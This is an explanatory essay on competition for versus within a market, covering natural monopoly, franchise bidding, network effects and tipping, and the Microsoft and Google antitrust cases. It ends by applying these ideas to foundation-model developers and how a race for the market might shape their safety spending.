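# Competition for the market and competition in the market for foundation models

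## Competing for a market and competing within one

Economists distinguish competition in the market from competition for the market. In the first, several sellers coexist and compete for customers on price and quality, as supermarkets and airlines do. In the second, firms compete to become the dominant supplier, and the winner serves most or all customers, at least for a time. The distinction dates from the nineteenth century, when reformers used it in arguments about water and gas supply. Economists and courts later applied it to software and internet search. It is now relevant to foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the developers of these models are competing for the market rather than in it, each has more to lose by coming second and may give up more testing or caution to avoid it.

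### Bidding for a monopoly

The idea took its modern form in "Why Regulate Utilities?" (1968), by the American economist Harold Demsetz. Some services cost least when a single firm provides them, since a second water company, for example, would need a second set of pipes. Demsetz argued that firms could still compete to become the single supplier. If the state invites bids for the exclusive right to serve and gives it to whoever offers the lowest price, firms compete before the service begins. He said the usual view, that a single supplier would charge monopoly prices unless the state regulated it, confused the number of firms that end up supplying a service with the number that could offer to supply it.

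His example was car licence plates, which he assumed were cheapest when one firm made them all. Many firms could still bid for the yearly contract, and the winning price would be close to the cost of making a plate. Crain and Ekelund (1976), in *Chadwick and Demsetz on Competition and Regulation*, summarise the argument as requiring plenty of potential bidders and costs of collusion high enough to stop them from fixing the result.

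The principle was over a century old. In 1859 Edwin Chadwick, an English sanitary reformer, distinguished competition "for the field" from competition within it. He found seven water companies in London, six of which had begun as competitors. Many streets had two or three sets of pipes under them, he wrote, and nearly three-fifths of the water was wasted. In Paris the city had merged its rival gas companies under a single contract, and Chadwick reported that private customers' bills fell by 30%.

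The technical name for the cost condition is natural monopoly. Joskow (2005), in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, defines it as a market in which one firm can produce whatever quantity customers demand more cheaply than two or more firms could. For two firms making quantities Q1 and Q2, with C standing for total cost, the condition is:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

The simplest case is a firm with a fixed cost F and a cost c per unit, so that C(Q) = F + cQ. Let F be 100 and c be 1. One firm making 100 units spends 200. Two firms making 50 each spend 300 in total, because each pays the fixed cost. Whether the condition holds also depends on the size of the market. Joskow gives the example of a firm whose total cost is 1 + Q², so that each extra unit costs more than the last. A single firm is then cheapest only up to a total output of about 1.4, and beyond that two firms can produce the same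 amount for less. A market can therefore stop being a natural monopoly as demand grows.

Demsetz's result holds only if firms bid by offering low prices. If the state instead sells the right to the firm that pays the most for it, the winner recovers the payment by charging monopoly prices, and the treasury gains at customers' expense. Even when firms bid on price, the economist Lester Telser objected, bidding drives the price down to average cost, which includes a share of F, while textbook efficiency calls for a price equal to the cost of one more unit. Demsetz granted that such pricing was a secondary matter in his article, and doubted that regulators did any better at it.

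### Holding the winner to its bid

The more damaging objection is that the winner must somehow be made to keep its promises after the auction. Oliver Williamson raised it in reply to Demsetz in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) and restated it in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A yearly order for licence plates is easy to specify, and a firm that loses the contract can use its machines for something else. Electricity and cable television, however, need immovable equipment that lasts for decades, and over that time costs, technology and demand will change in ways that no contract can list in advance.

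With a long contract, the winner can come back and ask for better terms. The city may refuse, but replacing a supplier means lawsuits, interrupted service and an admission that the city chose badly, so officials tend to settle. Short contracts with frequent rebidding are meant to avoid this, but by the second auction the incumbent owns the network and employs the people who know how to run it. A challenger must buy the equipment, and the two sides have good reason to disagree about the price, so the city is left negotiating with the incumbent. It can send auditors, inspect quality and appoint arbitrators, but Williamson argues that by then it has built something very like the regulator the auction was meant to replace.

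His evidence was the cable television franchise in Oakland, California. In July 1970 a local company, Focus Cable, won with a bid of $1.70 a month for the basic service, against $3.48 from the next lowest bidder and $5.95 from a third, TelePrompTer. TelePrompTer then agreed to finance Focus, with an option to take 80% of it. The auction had left the price of a second, fuller service to be negotiated later, and most subscribers turned out to want that one. In March 1971 the city approved a price of $4.45 a month for it, one day after Focus asked. Construction then fell behind schedule, costs rose, and Focus asked for more time, smaller penalties and a cheaper cable design.

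Williamson himself said that Oakland was unrepresentative and had more trouble than usual. London Underground later put a thirty-year contract for its electricity network out to tender, and *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that Oakland's problems did not recur. Joskow seems about right that bidding suits services such as rubbish collection and ambulances, where the equipment can move to another town and the task is easy to define. It is less suited to the industries people usually think of as natural monopolies.

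### Contests without an auctioneer

Most contests for a market have no auction. The OECD's page *Competition for the market* includes patent-based monopolies and digital platforms that gain value from scale. In such cases, no public body sets the terms. Firms compete by spending on research, selling below cost to gain users, or launching early, and nothing obliges the winner to charge a low price afterwards. Demsetz's conclusion about prices therefore does not apply to these cases, even where his description of the rivalry does.

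Evans and Schmalensee (2002), in *Some Economic Aspects of Antitrust Analysis in Dynamically Competitive Industries*, describe competition in software, biotechnology and similar industries as a series of races to create or replace a product category. Firms invest heavily, and the winner takes a large market share and high profits for a while. In older industries, firms compete mainly over price and output and improve their products in small steps. Research and development spending reflects this difference, averaging 6.8% of sales among the twenty most valuable companies on US stock markets in 2000 and 3.6% among the survivors from the 1970 list.

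An observer would expect roughly the following under each kind of competition.

| | Competition for the market | Competition in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Low, perhaps below cost, during the contest; well above running cost once a firm has won | Close to cost, because customers have alternatives |
| Shares | One very large share, which may pass suddenly to another firm | Several lasting shares, which shift by degrees |
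| Entry | A newcomer needs a major innovation | A newcomer can gain a foothold with a slightly better or cheaper product |
| Profits | High for the winner, losses for most others | Moderate, and spread over several firms |
| Investment | Heavy research spending before any return | Steady spending on improvements and capacity |

A snapshot of a market can mislead about which kind of competition is under way. Early in a contest for the market there are several sellers, falling prices and shifting shares, much as there would be if all the sellers were going to survive. A dominant share is also ambiguous, since the firm that holds it may be secure or may be one invention away from losing it. Evans and Schmalensee stress the second possibility, using the example of Linux, an operating system that a graduate student began as a hobby and that had reached 24.4% of new installations on servers. Telling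 the two kinds of competition apart takes evidence of whether a lead helps a firm gain the next customer or wears off over time.

### How a market tips

A lead can grow because of a network effect, which exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, where each new subscriber is another person to call. It can also be indirect, as when more users of an operating system attract more software developers, whose programs make the system more useful to everybody. Markets with network effects tend towards a single product, as the D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, noted in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), citing Demsetz.

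Suppose that a product's value to a user is its quality plus 10 times its share of users. Seller A has 70% of the users and seller B has 30%, so A's share adds 7 points and B's adds 3. B's quality must therefore be more than 4 points higher than A's to win a new user.

The size of this handicap depends on when B arrives. If A's share is s, its advantage is 10s − 10(1 − s), or 20s − 10. That comes to 2 points when A has 60% of users, 4 points at 70% and 8 points at 90%. Now let B's product be 3 points better. As long as A has less than 65%, new users pick B and A's share shrinks. Above 65% they pick A, although it is the worse product, and each one who does so raises the bar for B. The market has tipped: the leader's advantage feeds on itself and rivals fall away. The time before that, while it is still open who will dominate, is the pre-tipping window. (The example assumes that people judge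 by present shares. If they expect B to win, they may choose it sooner, which is one reason why firms in such contests work hard to look like winners.)

Multi-homing, the use of several competing suppliers at once, weakens the effect. Suppose half of each seller's users also use the other's product. A then reaches its own 70% and half of B's 30%, or 85% of all users. B reaches its own 30% and half of A's 70%, or 65%. If value depends on how many people a product reaches, A's advantage falls from 4 points to 2. If everyone uses both products, this advantage disappears and the products differ only in quality.

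A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or stored data by changing supplier. If one of A's existing customers faces a switching cost equivalent to 2 points, B must be more than 6 points better to win that customer, but still only a little over 4 points better to win a new one. Switching costs help a seller keep its existing customers but don't attract others. In a market with high switching costs and no network effects, several sellers can stay in business for years, each with its own captive customers.

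### Training costs, running costs and safety

A foundation model's costs have the form F + cQ. Training is the fixed cost, F. The developer pays for chips, electricity, data and researchers before it sells anything, and this cost is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Running the model is the cost per unit, c, since every answer takes computing time. This per-unit cost sets AI apart from ordinary software, where another copy costs almost nothing.

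Some invented figures show why the difference matters. If training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent to produce, a single developer can supply 100 billion answers at an average cost of 2 cents each. Two developers who split the demand must each pay for training, which raises the average to 3 cents. At a trillion answers, the averages are 1.1 and 1.2 cents. The market still meets the definition of a natural monopoly, but the saving from having one supplier has fallen from a third to about a twelfth, and customers might pay that much for a choice. Developers also keep training new models, so they incur the fixed cost repeatedly, and it may grow, which strengthens the case for a single supplier. However, the definition applies to identical products, and models differ in what they do well, which leaves room for more than one.

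A safety trade-off means giving up testing, security, delay or alignment work (the effort to make a model act as its developers intend) to gain speed or share. The kind of competition could change the size of this trade-off, as the tipping example shows. Suppose the developer whose model is 3 points better than the leader's would like three more months for testing. The leader has 60% of users today and will have 70% by then. If the developer launches now, it wins new users and may take the market. If it tests first, the market will have tipped before it launches, and it will find few buyers even for a better and safer product. Without network effects or large switching costs, the developer would lose about three months of sales by waiting, because its better model would start winning customers on the day it launched.

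The temptation to skimp on safety could also differ in timing. In a contest for the market, it should be strongest before the market tips. A firm that has won can be more careful, unless a new invention could unseat it, in which case the pressure returns with each challenger. Where sellers coexist, a single delay hurts a developer less, but there is always another release to hurry, and thin profits leave less money for safety work that customers cannot see. However, customers who can easily leave can also punish a supplier whose model does harm. Economists model such situations as contests in which each developer chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. That choice depends on the developer's own estimate of the prize, so a company that wrongly expects the market to tip has the same reason to hurry as one that is right.

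## The Microsoft case and the applications barrier

In May 1998 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on almost all personal computers with Intel-compatible chips. They accused the company of illegally protecting that position, mainly against Netscape Navigator, then the leading web browser. After a 76-day trial, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found Microsoft liable on every count but one. In June 2000 he ordered it to split into two companies, one selling operating systems and the other applications. Microsoft appealed to the D.C. Circuit, where seven judges issued a joint opinion in June 2001. Microsoft argued in part that it competed for the market, against whatever product might one day replace Windows, so the judges had to consider how such competition affects the legal analysis.

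### Competition for the field

The judges wrote that once a product wins wide acceptance in a market with network effects, it becomes more or less entrenched. They described competition in such industries as "'for the field' rather than 'within the field.'" They added that in fast-changing industries the entrenchment may be temporary, because innovation may change the field itself. On this view, which goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, firms compete one after another for periods of dominance instead of side by side. Microsoft said that operating systems were such a market.

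The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether Microsoft was right, because the answer did "not appreciably alter our mission". Scholars disagreed about whether monopoly law should change for such industries. Network effects and rapid innovation might also offset each other. High profits could be a fair return on a risky investment, or they could come from customers who were unable to leave, and telling which would require a close study of the particular market. Microsoft had also argued only that courts should measure monopoly power differently, not that they should apply different rules of conduct.

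That concession narrowed the dispute a good deal. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on monopolies, a firm breaks the law if it has monopoly power, meaning that it can profitably charge well above the competitive price, and if it gained or kept that power by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. A monopoly won fairly is therefore legal, but the firm can still break the law by how it treats the next challenger. Microsoft's picture of the industry, in which dominance passes from one firm to another through innovation, was also a reason to take the exclusion of challengers seriously, because dominance can pass this way only if challengers get a chance to compete.

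### How the barrier works

An operating system is a platform for other programs. It contains ready-made routines, called application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers can use instead of writing their own code for tasks such as drawing a box on the screen. Windows had thousands of APIs. Every operating system has different APIs, so a developer must spend time and money rewriting, or "porting", a Windows program before it will run on another system.

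Most consumers prefer an operating system that already has many applications. Windows had more than 70,000, and Microsoft said it defied common sense to suppose that a rival needed as many, since each person uses only a few. Jackson answered, and the D.C. Circuit agreed, that buyers also value applications they don't currently use. They may later want a kind of program they have no use for today, or dislike the first one they try and want an alternative. They also expect their favourite programs to improve, and want the system that gets the new versions promptly.

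Most developers prefer to write for a system that already has many users. Suppose Windows has 95 million users and a rival system has 5 million, one user in a thousand would buy a certain program, and each sale earns the developer $20. The program would bring in $1.9 million on Windows and $100,000 on the rival system. If porting costs $200,000, the developer will write only for Windows, and the rival will have one fewer program to offer.

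These two preferences form a loop, which is the applications barrier to entry. Developers write for Windows because it has the users, and users stay because it has the programs. Windows had more than 95% of the market for Intel-compatible operating systems, and more than 80% including Apple's Mac OS. IBM's rival system, OS/2, had about 2,500 applications at its peak, which Microsoft cited as evidence that developers do write for smaller systems. The judges replied that the barrier could be effective without stopping every developer, and that OS/2 had been seriously held back because IBM struggled to attract more of them. OS/2 is only one case, and products fail for many reasons, but with 2,500 applications and IBM's backing, it was about as strong a challenger as one could expect.

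The barrier held back both newcomers and existing small rivals. According to the findings in the Justice Department's *The Applications Barrier to Entry* (2006), it would have done so even if Microsoft had charged well above the competitive price for a significant period. The Cato Institute, which criticised the ruling, quoted Jackson's conclusion that the cost to a newcomer of creating the many missing programs would be "prohibitively large".

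The barrier mattered in law because market share alone was not enough to prove monopoly power. The D.C. Circuit agreed with Microsoft that a large share can be misleading, but Jackson had avoided being misled by looking at what protected the share. In his conclusions of law, published by PBS, he held that the dominant share and the barrier together created a presumption of monopoly power.

### Microsoft's objections

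In its appeal brief, Microsoft denied that there were significant barriers to entry. It said that what Jackson called a barrier was only the popularity of Windows. The judges accepted that Windows might have won its position through foresight or quality. But the loop between users and developers protects the dominant system whatever its quality, so its owner can hold off even a better product. The judges concluded that the barrier was a feature of the market, not of Microsoft's popularity.

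Microsoft also argued that a barrier to entry must be a cost that falls more heavily on newcomers. It pointed out that every seller of an operating system has to persuade developers to write for it, and that Microsoft itself had spent heavily on this and was still spending. Economists disagree about this definition. Joe Bain counted costs that everyone bears as barriers, while George Stigler did not. The D.C. Circuit saw no need to choose, because newcomers were worse off even on Stigler's definition. When Microsoft entered the market with MS-DOS and the first version of Windows, it did not face a rival with as many users and applications as Windows later had. When it launched Windows 95 and 98, it could reuse the APIs of earlier versions, which made existing programs cheap to port, an option no other entrant had.

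Microsoft's objection closest to the idea of competition for the market was that software changes too fast for courts to infer monopoly power this way. It wanted courts to require direct proof from a company's behaviour, and argued that its own behaviour was evidence against monopoly power. It invested about 17% of its revenue in research and development, and Windows cost only a small fraction of the price of a computer.

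The judges answered that, even if the industry was uniquely dynamic in the long run, only substitutes that customers can turn to soon restrain a firm's prices. Jackson had looked for such substitutes among handheld devices and websites that ran applications, and had found none close to ready. Microsoft's behaviour did not prove much either, because a monopolist has good reason to spend on research, which can delay the arrival of competitors, and may choose to charge less than the price that would maximise its short-run profit. Jackson had also found that Microsoft set the price of Windows without considering its rivals' prices, which a firm facing real competition could hardly do.

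### Middleware and nascent threats

Middleware is software that runs on top of an operating system and offers developers its own APIs. Two examples were the browser Netscape Navigator and Java, a programming language and set of related software from Sun Microsystems. In May 1995, Netscape agreed to include Sun's software for running Java programs with every copy of Navigator, which put Java on many Windows machines.

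A developer who relied entirely on middleware's APIs could write a program once and sell it to users of any operating system that ran the middleware. In the example above, if porting cost $10,000 instead of $200,000, the developer would gain $90,000 by serving the rival system's users as well. With enough such programs, people could choose an operating system for its price and quality alone. Gilbert and Katz (2001) likewise concluded that Navigator and Java together could have lowered the barrier. But middleware did not yet have enough APIs to support popular applications, and Jackson found that it would take several years to constrain the price of Windows. It also needed a critical mass of users before developers would write for it, which is why Microsoft cared about its share of browser use.

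Jackson left middleware out of the market when he calculated Microsoft's share, since consumers could not yet use it in place of Windows. Microsoft argued that this was contradictory, because suppressing Navigator could not have preserved a monopoly if Navigator was too weak to count as a competitor.

The D.C. Circuit replied that the threat was nascent. Market definition covers products customers could switch to now or in the near future, but Section 2 is not limited to attacks on rivals that already offer such products. The court wrote that letting monopolists crush unproven competitors at will would defeat the purpose of the Act, particularly in industries where technology advances quickly.

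Microsoft's final defence concerned causation. Jackson had found insufficient evidence that Navigator and Java would by then have brought real competition to operating systems if Microsoft had left them alone. The judges held that the government did not have to prove this. It had to show that excluding nascent threats is the type of conduct reasonably capable of contributing significantly to continued monopoly power, and that Navigator and Java reasonably counted as such threats at the time. The judges admitted that this was a "rather edentulous test" (a toothless one). But nobody can reconstruct how a product would have developed without the exclusion, and a stricter test would reward monopolists for excluding rivals early, while they are still too small for anyone to prove what they might have become.

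A statement by Microsoft's own lawyer helped the government meet the test. The lawyer said at the hearing that a firm like Netscape, founded in 1994, could by mid-1995 be "clearly a potentially lethal competitor to Windows". The remark supported both Microsoft's argument that software markets change fast and the government's argument that Microsoft had reason to suppress Netscape.

### Which tactics broke the law

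The two cheapest ways to distribute a browser were to have computer makers install it and to have internet access providers bundle it with their software. Microsoft's licences prohibited computer makers from removing the icon for its browser, Internet Explorer. Many makers then left Navigator out, because two browsers would confuse beginners and lead to expensive support calls. Microsoft also had exclusive deals with fourteen of the top fifteen access providers in North America. One of them, AOL, agreed to supply other browsers to no more than 15% of its subscribers. Apple made Internet Explorer its default browser after Microsoft threatened to stop producing Office for the Macintosh.

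Cass and Hylton (1999), in *Preserving Competition*, cited Demsetz in defending the AOL contract. AOL was choosing one browser to build into its software, so the winner would shut out the other company until the contract expired. They asked why a contest that Netscape could lawfully have won became unlawful when Microsoft won it. (Both were consultants to Microsoft, which helped fund the article.) The AOL deal alone does look like a small franchise auction, but the D.C. Circuit considered the deals together. They covered a large majority of subscribers and kept Navigator's usage too low to threaten Windows. Microsoft's only explanation for demanding exclusivity was that it wanted to keep developers focused on its APIs, which amounted to saying that it wanted to keep its monopoly.

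The judges allowed other aggressive tactics. Microsoft could give its browser away, and even pay companies to take it. It could also build a version of Java that was incompatible with Sun's, since Java programs ran faster on it. But it broke the law by misleading developers about the tools it supplied with that version. Programmers who thought they were writing software for every system found that it ran only on Windows. Microsoft's aim, according to an internal document, was to "kill cross-platform Java". Microsoft also broke the law by threatening to withhold support from the chip maker Intel unless Intel stopped helping Sun. Broadly, a dominant firm may win users with a low price or a better product, but it may not block the routes by which a challenger would reach them.

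### The outcome

| Issue | Trial court | On appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Illegally maintaining the operating system monopoly | Liable | Upheld for most of the conduct |
| Attempting to monopolise browsers | Liable | Reversed |
| Tying Internet Explorer to Windows | Liable under a rule of automatic illegality | Sent back for a trial weighing harms against benefits |
| Splitting the company | Ordered | Set aside |

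The browser claim failed because the government had neither defined a browser market nor shown that barriers to entry protected it. The government suggested that network effects might protect the market, but the judges replied that using the term was not enough to make the case. They had seen no evidence, for example, of what it would cost to adapt a website to a different browser, or that people were more reluctant to change browsers than breakfast cereals. The government had therefore proven a barrier protecting Windows, but not one protecting the browser that Microsoft gave away with it in the same period.

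The appeal judges overturned the break-up order because Jackson had held no hearing on the disputed facts about remedies, had barely explained his choice, and had based it on findings of liability that no longer stood. They sent the case to a different judge because he had also given secret interviews to journalists while it was under way. They warned that the lenient test of causation applied only to liability, and that a court would need clearer evidence that the illegal conduct had created or preserved a company's power before breaking it up. A court can therefore use the nascent-threat doctrine to find that a monopolist broke the law by crushing a young rival, but uncertainty about what the rival would have become makes it hard to justify a drastic remedy.

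The Justice Department stopped seeking to break up Microsoft in September 2001 and settled with the company that November. The settlement required Microsoft to let computer makers install and promote rival middleware, and to disclose the APIs that its own middleware used. The new trial judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved the settlement in 2002.

### Stricter or looser rules for network industries

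The appeal judges cited a 1999 exchange to show that scholars disagreed. Steven Salop and Craig Romaine, consultants to clients considering action against Microsoft, had argued that exclusion in networked high-tech industries deserves heightened scrutiny because monopolies there last longer, entry is harder, and exclusion may deter innovation. According to Cass and Hylton, Salop and Romaine proposed that courts weigh the harm from a monopolist's conduct against the benefit to consumers. In their example, a firm would lose under this test because its product improvement is worth $5 to each user but also raises the barriers to competition enough to let it charge $50 more.

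Cass and Hylton preferred a test under which a monopolist is liable only if its conduct has no plausible purpose except to exclude rivals, so that a real improvement would normally be a defence. They thought the balancing test could condemn almost anything. Salop and Romaine, for example, objected to Microsoft's contracts with computer makers expiring on different dates, because a rival could not then sign up all the makers at once. Cass and Hylton suspected that they would also have objected to contracts that expired together, because a rival could not then sign up any makers in the meantime. Other critics had similar worries, and one Cato Institute paper warned that under such theories even a price cut by a market leader would attract closer scrutiny.

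This rested on the claim that wrongly convicting a firm does more lasting harm than wrongly clearing one. When a court wrongly clears a monopolist, Cass and Hylton argued, high profits attract new entrants, who in time undo the damage. No such force corrects a wrongful conviction, which discourages firms from competing hard and encourages them to sue rivals who do. They saw no reason to think that network industries were different. Entry is less likely to succeed there, but success is worth more, and investors consider the probability multiplied by the payoff. If an attempt to enter costs $10 million, investors should be as willing to make it for a 5% chance of winning $200 million as for a 20% chance of winning $50 million, because both chances are worth $10 million.

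This argument is sound about investors but leaves out customers. If each attempt to unseat the incumbent has a 5% chance of success instead of 20%, and attempts come equally often, customers wait about four times as long for relief. The entry that is supposed to correct a wrongful acquittal is therefore slowest in the markets that worried Salop and Romaine. But Salop and Romaine had not shown that courts could do the weighing accurately. Cass and Hylton conceded that they could not say whether network markets were distinctive enough to merit different treatment, and put the burden of proof on those who wanted a new rule.

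The D.C. Circuit adopted no special rule for network industries. Its general test allows courts to weigh harm to competition against a company's justification, as Salop and Romaine wished. The judges did this when they let Microsoft forbid computer makers to replace the Windows desktop automatically at start-up, because the harm to competition was slight and the change to Microsoft's copyrighted work was drastic. But they accepted no justification for any of the conduct they condemned, so most of it would probably have failed Cass and Hylton's test too.

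## The Google search case and bidding for defaults

In October 2020, the Justice Department and eleven states sued Google over how it distributed its search engine. Another 38 states and territories followed in December. Google was paying browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers to make it the default, the search engine that handles a query unless the user picks another. Google argued that its rivals were free to compete for the same contracts. Judge Amit Mehta heard a nine-week trial in late 2023 and ruled against Google on 5 August 2024. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024) rejected Google's argument in a section headed "'Competition for the Contract' Is No Defense."

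### The contracts and Google's argument

Google handled about 80% of US search queries in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had about 6%. In 2021 Google paid its partners $26.3 billion, roughly four times all its other search costs combined.

The largest contract made Google the only preset search engine in Apple's Safari browser. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), Google's first licence to Apple did not require exclusivity. Google began paying for exclusivity in 2005, when it feared Yahoo might replace it. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to set other defaults while still receiving a share of revenue, and Google refused. Android phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to preinstall Chrome and put Google's search widget on the home screen. Under separate deals, Google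 paid phone makers and carriers a share of advertising revenue for not preinstalling rival search engines.

Google said it won these contracts because its product was better. By its account, Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had each decided to build in one default, and Google offered them the best results and the most advertising revenue. Google also said it had foreseen the growth of search on phones, which Microsoft missed.

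Earlier rulings supported this argument. In *Paddock Publications v. Chicago Tribune* (1996), a federal appeals court said that competition for the contract provides "the benefits of exclusivity and rivalry simultaneously". In *Walker v. U-Haul* (1984), another held that the Sherman Act does not punish a monopolist whose position was "thrust upon" it. In the 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, the court said that a successful firm, "urged to compete, must not be turned upon when he wins". This reasoning is close to Demsetz's, and to Cass and Hylton's defence of the AOL deal. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* notes that courts have sometimes counted such competition against claims that exclusive contracts are harmful.

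### Why the defence failed

Mehta accepted most of Google's account of the facts, including that it had the best search engine and had kept improving it. Microsoft had offered Bing to Apple several times, and DuckDuckGo, a small rival, had bid to handle private browsing in Safari. Both companies failed partly because their search results were worse. But Mehta concluded that there was no genuine competition for the contracts, because Google was the only bidder that could realistically win.

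A rival had taken a default from Google only once in 22 years, when Yahoo won Firefox in 2014, and Mozilla returned to Google three years later. Two notable search engines had entered the market in fifteen years. DuckDuckGo had reached a 2.1% share after more than a decade, and Neeva, founded by a former Google executive, had closed. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that there was "no price that Microsoft could ever offer" to have Bing preloaded. Mozilla had told the Justice Department that switching would be "a losing proposition", and Verizon had calculated that leaving Google would put $1.4 billion at risk.

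Google could fairly read Cue's remark as praise for its product, so Mehta asked Neeva's founder why a company with the best search engine would also pay billions to be the default. The founder answered that the payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place".

Google also argued that its case differed from Microsoft's because Microsoft had changed its behaviour to stop Netscape, whereas Google had been signing much the same contracts since before it was dominant. Mehta replied that a contract can be harmless when a small firm signs it and exclusionary when a monopolist does. The charge against Google, like the one against Microsoft, concerned how it had kept its monopoly rather than how it had won it.

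Exclusive contracts worry courts less when they are rebid often, because the losing bidders soon get another chance. Apple's contract, however, ran for five years with options for five more, and the other partners' contracts ran for two or three years. Partners could not leave early without cause, and they usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else. As in Williamson's objection to franchise auctions, the incumbent had an advantage at renewal, here from its data rather than a cable network.

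### The loop between defaults and quality

A search engine records which results people click, how long they stay, and whether they come back to try another link. These records show which pages answered which queries, and they are especially useful for rare queries. Mehta described how an advantage in data builds on itself:

1. More data about users improves the search results.
2. Better results attract more users, and the data also makes advertisements more effective.
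3. More users and more effective advertisements attract more advertisers.
4. More advertisers bring in more revenue.
5. The revenue pays for default placements and further investment, which bring in more queries and so more data.

Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. One of its main ranking systems, NavBoost, used thirteen months of click and query data. Bing would have needed more than seventeen years to collect as much.

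Suppose a browser's searches earn Google $10 billion a year. A rival with less data targets advertisements less accurately and would earn $6 billion from the same searches. If the browser switched to the rival, a quarter of the searches would still go to Google because some users would change the setting back. The rival can therefore afford to bid at most $4.5 billion, while Google would lose $7.5 billion by losing the contract. Google wins by bidding slightly more than $4.5 billion. The rival gains no data from losing, so it can't bid any more next time. The real gap may have been large, since an economist who testified for Google said there was "a lot of headroom" between its revenues and what it paid.

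Google paid the companies that controlled the defaults, whereas the bidders in Demsetz's auction offer low prices to customers. It paid Apple $20 billion in 2022. Mehta found that Google could raise the price of text advertisements, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without losing business to competitors, and that the profits helped pay for the next round of contracts. The payments also gave Apple a good reason not to build its own search engine, which removed one of the few companies that could have competed with Google.

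Google said the court was overstating the importance of data. Its expert Edward Fox retrained several of Google's ranking systems on roughly as much data as Bing had, and asked human raters to judge the results. He concluded that the difference in data explained only 2.9% of the gap in quality between the two search engines. Mehta gave the experiment little weight. Google had not followed it up or used it to save on data storage, and senior search employees had never heard of it.

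These are grounds for suspicion, but they don't identify a flaw in the experiment. Mehta's other answer is more convincing. If Bing had reached the point where extra data added little, it had needed decades and a deal for Yahoo's data to get there, so a newcomer would still be far short of it. Desktop search gives Google's position some support, because Bing's quality there nearly matched Google's with much less data. But Google still handled 80% of searches on Windows computers, so data was not its only advantage. Mehta also pointed to brand and habit.

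### How much of the market the contracts covered

Exclusive contracts violate Section 2 only if they close off, or "foreclose," a substantial share of the market to rivals. The government's economist, Michael Whinston, calculated that half of all US queries went through defaults that the contracts covered.

| Route | Share of US search queries |
|---|---|
| Apple's Safari browser | 28% |
| Android contracts with phone makers and carriers | 19.4% |
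| Other browsers, such as Firefox | 2.3% |

Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, which Whinston left out. For text advertisements the foreclosed share was 45%.

Google accepted the arithmetic but argued that the right measure was the number of queries rivals would have gained without the contracts, since many of these users would have chosen Google anyway. It also argued that foreclosure was zero because anyone can change a default. Mehta answered that people rarely do. In 2020, only 5.1% of searches on iPhones and iPads went to a rival by some route other than the default.

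Google's first point is harder to dismiss, because Whinston himself had testified that foreclosure is "ideally" measured against a world without the contracts. Mehta, following the Microsoft ruling, held that the law did not require this comparison. The 50% is therefore the share of the market the contracts covered, and rivals would have won only some of it without them.

### Generative AI and the choice of remedy

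The government asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, and possibly Android later, and to ban it from paying for defaults. Google wanted only a three-year ban on exclusive contracts. In his ruling of 2 September 2025 in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing described it as a nascent threat. The hearing then became partly about keeping Google from extending its dominance in search to AI.

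Mehta called the AI market highly competitive. Many companies had entered, they could raise plenty of capital, and the leader in quality kept changing. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI over 200 million, Google's own Gemini app 140 million and xAI's Grok 75 million. Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

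Other evidence showed that no rival had taken market share from Google in search. Google's AI Overviews, which answer a query above the usual links, had increased searches by 1.5% to 2%. Chatbots had not replaced search engines for people who wanted to buy something or reach a particular website. Chatbot use was also more concentrated than "highly competitive" might suggest, since OpenAI put its own share of the US market at about 85% in December 2024. Mehta's evidence of entry and changes in the lead shows that the AI market was open in early 2025, but a contest for the market is also open before the market tips to one firm.

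Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome or Android, saying that Google had not used either to impose the illegal restraints. He also followed the judges in the Microsoft case in requiring stronger evidence of causation for so drastic a remedy. He found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's dominance, but that Google's engineering and Microsoft's slowness in mobile search had also helped.

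He also let Google keep paying for defaults, as long as the deals were not exclusive. A ban on payments would almost certainly have caused Google's partners substantial harm, in some cases "crippling". Mozilla, for example, got 80% of its operating revenue from Google's placements in Firefox. In the example above, if Google were not allowed to pay, the rival would need to outbid only other small search engines. It could win the browser's contract for less than $4.5 billion, and the browser's income might collapse. Mehta said he was prepared to reconsider a ban if the other remedies did not substantially restore competition.

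### What the judgment requires

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December, lasts six years. Google may not pay phone makers or carriers to exclude rival search engines, browsers or AI products, or require them to install Google's own products to get its app store. Every default deal must end within a year. Apple and other browser makers must be free to promote competitors, and Google may not make payment for a default on one device depend on getting the default on another.

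The judgment also requires Google to share data at marginal cost with "qualified competitors". They receive a list of the web pages in its search index, with details such as when Google last visited each page and how likely it is to be spam. They also receive the user data behind two of Google's ranking systems, but not the algorithms. Google must also supply them with search results on ordinary commercial terms. They may use these results for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year, and the limit then falls to push them to build their own search engines.

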